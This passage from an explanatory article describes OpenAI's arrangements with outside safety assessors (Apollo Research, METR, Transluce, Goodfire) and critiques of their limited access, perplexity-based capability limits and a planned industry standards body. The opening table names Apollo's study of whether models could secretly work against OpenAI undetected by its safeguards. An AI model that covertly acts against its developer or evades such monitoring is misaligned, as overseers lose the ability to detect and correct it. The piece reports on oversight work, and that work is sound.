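| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including failures that its own tests missed | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
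| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests for alignment after training | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms protect its independence fairly well. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run. Transluce will see safety-case documents and plans a second, broader assessment in early 2027.

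But Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi argues these agreements fall well short of that. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI says it is balancing deep access against security and confidentiality, and that norms for such assessments don't yet exist. The assessors investigate and report, but OpenAI still decides whether a run continues.

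The proposed capability limits have the same weakness. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company has also not specified who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

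Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. It could give assessors common criteria, but those criteria would also apply to the founders' own safety cases. To do the job of a nuclear regulator, the body would need the power to reject a founder's safety case and stop the training run.
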